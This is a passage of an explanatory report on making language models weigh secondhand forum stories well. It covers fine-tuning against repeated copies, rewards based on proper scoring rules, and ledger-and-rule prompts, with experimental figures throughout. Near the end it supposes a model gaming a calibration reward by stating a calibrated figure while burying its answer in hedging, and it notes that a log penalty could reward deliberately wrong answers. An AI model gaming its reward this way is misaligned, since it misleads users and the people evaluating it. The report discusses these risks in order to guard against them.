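D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. The 0.2 term preserves the student's ordinary preferences, while the 0.8 term trains it to answer as if the repeated table weren't there. Suppose the teacher and student both give the registry's answer a probability of 60%, but the student's probability drops to 30% when a user's table appears twice. The 0.2 term is then zero. The 0.8 term is 0.8 × (0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7)),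 or about 0.15, so training raises the student's probability back towards 60%.

The researchers used 1,500 pairs built from 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and named people as the sources. They held back 225 pairs to decide when to stop training, then finished with 200 steps on the imitation term alone. Each run took less than an hour on one graphics card. They tested the trained model on 361 other entities, with government offices and social media users as the sources, two types that had not appeared in training, and averaged the results of seven runs.

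| Sources in conflict | Repetition effect before | Repetition effect after | Preference for government before | Preference for government after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and no named source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government and social media user | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

The top row contains the paper's headline figures, a 79.2% cut in the repetition effect with 72.5% of the original preference kept. Both come from fine-tuning combined with a prompt that told the model to assess the sources' credibility, so they don't show what fine-tuning achieves alone. In the other row, the preference for government nearly tripled, possibly because of that prompt. If the goal is to keep the model's preferences the same, that increase is an unwanted change, even if it looks like an improvement.

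The bigger limitation is that the student learns to give the teacher's answer, whether or not it was the better answer. The copies were also exact and laid out in tidy tables, and the model could reply only with a letter. It might not treat a blog that retells the supplement post in new words as a copy.

The training might also make a model ignore real corroboration. The student learned that a second table changes nothing, and afterwards it also responded less when two different users each submitted the same table. That is defensible for identical tables. Nobody seems to have tried it, but a developer could keep the model responsive to independent reports by adding training pairs in which the extra report comes from a separate observer, such as the sister with the hospital chart, and setting the target by multiplying the likelihood ratios.

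### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Another kind of fine-tuning rewards a model for stating the right probability. It relies on *proper scoring rules*, penalties that are lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true one. The Brier score from the previous section is such a rule. Suppose that 20 of 100 similar stories prove true. A model that gives each of them 20% has an average penalty of:

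(20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.16

Stating 60% gives a penalty of 0.32. Stating 0% for every story gives 0.20, the same as stating 40%, so the rule penalizes too little belief as well as too much. Some reasonable-looking penalties don't do this. If the penalty were simply the distance between the probability and the outcome, stating 0% would give 0.20 and the honest 20% would give 0.32, so training on it would teach a model to dismiss all 100 stories.

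Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built the Brier score into reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use to improve reasoning. Such training often pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Their model states an answer and its confidence q, and receives:

reward = C − (q − C)²

C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A correct answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one given with 90% confidence scores −0.81. A model can't gain by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, because that scores 0, while an honest answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average. Some other proper scoring rules would reward being wrong on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would score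 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that each require two Wikipedia paragraphs. They often removed one or both paragraphs, so the model had to notice when it lacked evidence. The new reward cut the calibration error from 37 points under ordinary training to 3, and accuracy hardly changed (63.0% to 62.1%). On six tests of other kinds, it cut the error from 46 points to 21, so the model's stated confidence was still far off on unfamiliar questions.

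That gap matters for forum stories because none of the tests by Damani and colleagues covers testimony. Their model was trained to notice when a paragraph was missing, but it never had to assess whether a paragraph it was given was true. A model could learn to spot missing paragraphs perfectly and still accept every secondhand story it reads on a forum.

Newer work has changed the reward. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. In its comparison, a model trained with the Brier reward on trivia had a calibration error of about 16 points on trivia and 33 on maths problems, which again suggests that calibration transfers poorly. *RL-ARC* (2026) also scores the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning. No published version of this training appears to use secondhand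 reports.

A related method trains the model to copy correct reasoning about uncertainty instead of training it on outcomes. In a task designed by Qiu and colleagues, an assistant recommends flights to a user whose preferences it has to infer over several rounds. They trained one model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of a program that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. They found that training on the program's recommendations worked better, even though the program is often wrong in the early rounds. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) examines both trained models and the original.

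The same reasoning applies to the supplement post. If the evidence justifies a credence of 14%, the model should learn to say 14%, even in a case where the cousin really did lose liver function. The invented cases in the previous section could supply thousands of such targets, because their notes list every error rate. In the flight task, the assistant learns about the user from the user's own choices, so the task doesn't test how it weighs testimony.

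### Restating the facts, a ledger and a rule

Prompts can do more than the earlier failures suggest. Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark showed that models can recognise the better of two track records without using it, reran their 500 scenarios on three Qwen models with extra text before the final question. None of the additions contained new evidence:

- irrelevant text of about the same length as the ledger;
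- the facts about each source, its record and its evidence, restated in prose;
- the same facts in a *ledger*, arranged by source and by which evidence each report came from;
- the ledger followed by a general rule.

Under the rule, the model should consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. It should not count repeats of the same evidence as corroboration or let the order of the text determine its answer. The table shows how much swapping the two sources' records changed the models' answers, in percentage points.

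| Model | Original prompt | Irrelevant text | Facts restated | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 13.6 | 17.8 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and the rule helped them much more. Arranging the facts in a ledger added little to their use of track records, but it increased each model's response to a report with a separate origin by about 10 points. Because the rule always came with the ledger, the experiment can't show whether the rule would work without the ledger.

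The ledger and rule also reduced the effect of paragraph order on Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 points to 1.7, though irrelevant text alone reduced it to 16.0. Without this comparison, a developer testing a new prompt would have credited the prompt with all of the improvement.

The track records had no effect on the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, under any prompt, even though it could usually identify the better one. The rule raised its response to a separate origin from 36.2 points with the ledger alone to 58.2, but every addition to the prompt made it more sensitive to paragraph order than it had been at the start. A prompt that helps a large model can therefore make a smaller, cheaper model from the same family perform worse.

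Qwen3.5-27B also failed to follow one of the rule's explicit instructions. When a new messenger passed on a record that the model had already seen, its support for the reported answer should not have risen, but it rose by 6.6 points with the original prompt and by 13.6 with the ledger and rule. When the first messenger honestly repeated the record, support fell by 17.2 points with the ledger and rule, although it had barely changed with the original prompt.

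In these scenarios the researchers wrote the ledger from facts they had invented. An assistant would have to write it from the thread, where the facts may be missing. For the supplement, it might look like this:

| Text | Who observed something | Origin | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | The cousin | The cousin's account, through a friend | One secondhand report |
| Blog with the same details | Nobody new | The original post | Nothing |
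| Comment by the cousin's sister | The sister, who read the hospital chart | A separate observation | A second report about the same patient |
| Comment by a user with jaundice | That user | A separate case | A second patient |
| "My friend's liver failed too" | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly the same case |

A model is likely to go wrong in the last row. If it guesses the missing origin, the rule will treat the guess as a fact. The prompt should therefore allow "unknown" as an entry.

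### Too sceptical, too deferential or too vague

Blanket scepticism, which Pradhan and Goley's checklist produced in two Claude models, can also come from training. Suppose half of the stories in a training set are of a kind that proves true 35% of the time, and the other half are of a kind that proves true 5% of the time. A model that gives every story a 20% probability has a Brier score of 0.16, while one that gives 35% to the first kind and 5% to the second scores 0.1375. Telling the two kinds apart improves the score by only 0.0225, whereas lowering a uniform 60% to a uniform 20% improves it by 0.16. Training may therefore produce a model that gives every story the same low probability. Such a model would have a very low calibration error, but the selectivity measure would reveal the problem.

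Source labels and credibility prompts carry the opposite risk, that a model will defer too much to institutions. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official account. The women with pelvic mesh were an example. Forgers can also exploit deference by faking a trusted source. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, invented web addresses improved a model's answers too, so a label can work without a real source behind it. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which studied how models that read images treat eight news outlets, warns that someone could exploit a trusted name to make false content look credible or to suppress true content. A label should come from the retrieval system, which has the page's address, and never from the text of the page.

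The most deferential design retrieves only from an approved list of sources. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), these sources can be trusted but can't cover every question. For example, in early 2021 such a service would have had little information about vaccines and periods.

None of the experiments here shows a model hedging so much that it hides the answer, but the training methods leave room for it. Damani and colleagues' model states its confidence in a field separate from its answer. A model could put a well-calibrated 14% in that field and then write four paragraphs about the limits of anecdotes without losing any reward. A developer can guard against this by grading the written reply as well, for example on whether a reader can tell from it what to do about dark urine and whether it still identifies the story as secondhand.

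### A suggested order

This order is inferred from the experiments above, because nobody has compared these methods on the same stories. It starts with the changes that are easiest to undo.

1. Measure the model on paired stories before changing anything, and include a prompt with irrelevant added text for comparison.
2. In retrieval, merge exact copies and keep a record of who posted them. This is untested as a way to improve credences, but it removes copies that could sway the model.
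3. Add a ledger and a weighting rule to the prompt. This made two 27B models use track records in invented scenarios. Whether it works on real threads, or on ledgers that the model writes itself, is untested.
4. If copies still sway the model, or if it is too small to follow the rule, fine-tune it on pairs with and without a repeated report. The published method worked on one small model with help from a prompt. Adding pairs with a separate witness is untested but seems necessary.
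5. Train its stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule, using invented cases with known error rates and rumours that investigators later settled. The reward works on trivia, maths and questions with missing evidence, and its use on testimony is untested.
6. When training a new model, keep the forum text and label it with its source. Labels speed up training and can steer answers, but nobody has shown that they improve the weight a model gives to a story.
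7. Remove a forum from the training data only if tests show that its text does harm that the other steps can't fix. Advertisements and copied posts are better candidates for removal than patients' own accounts.
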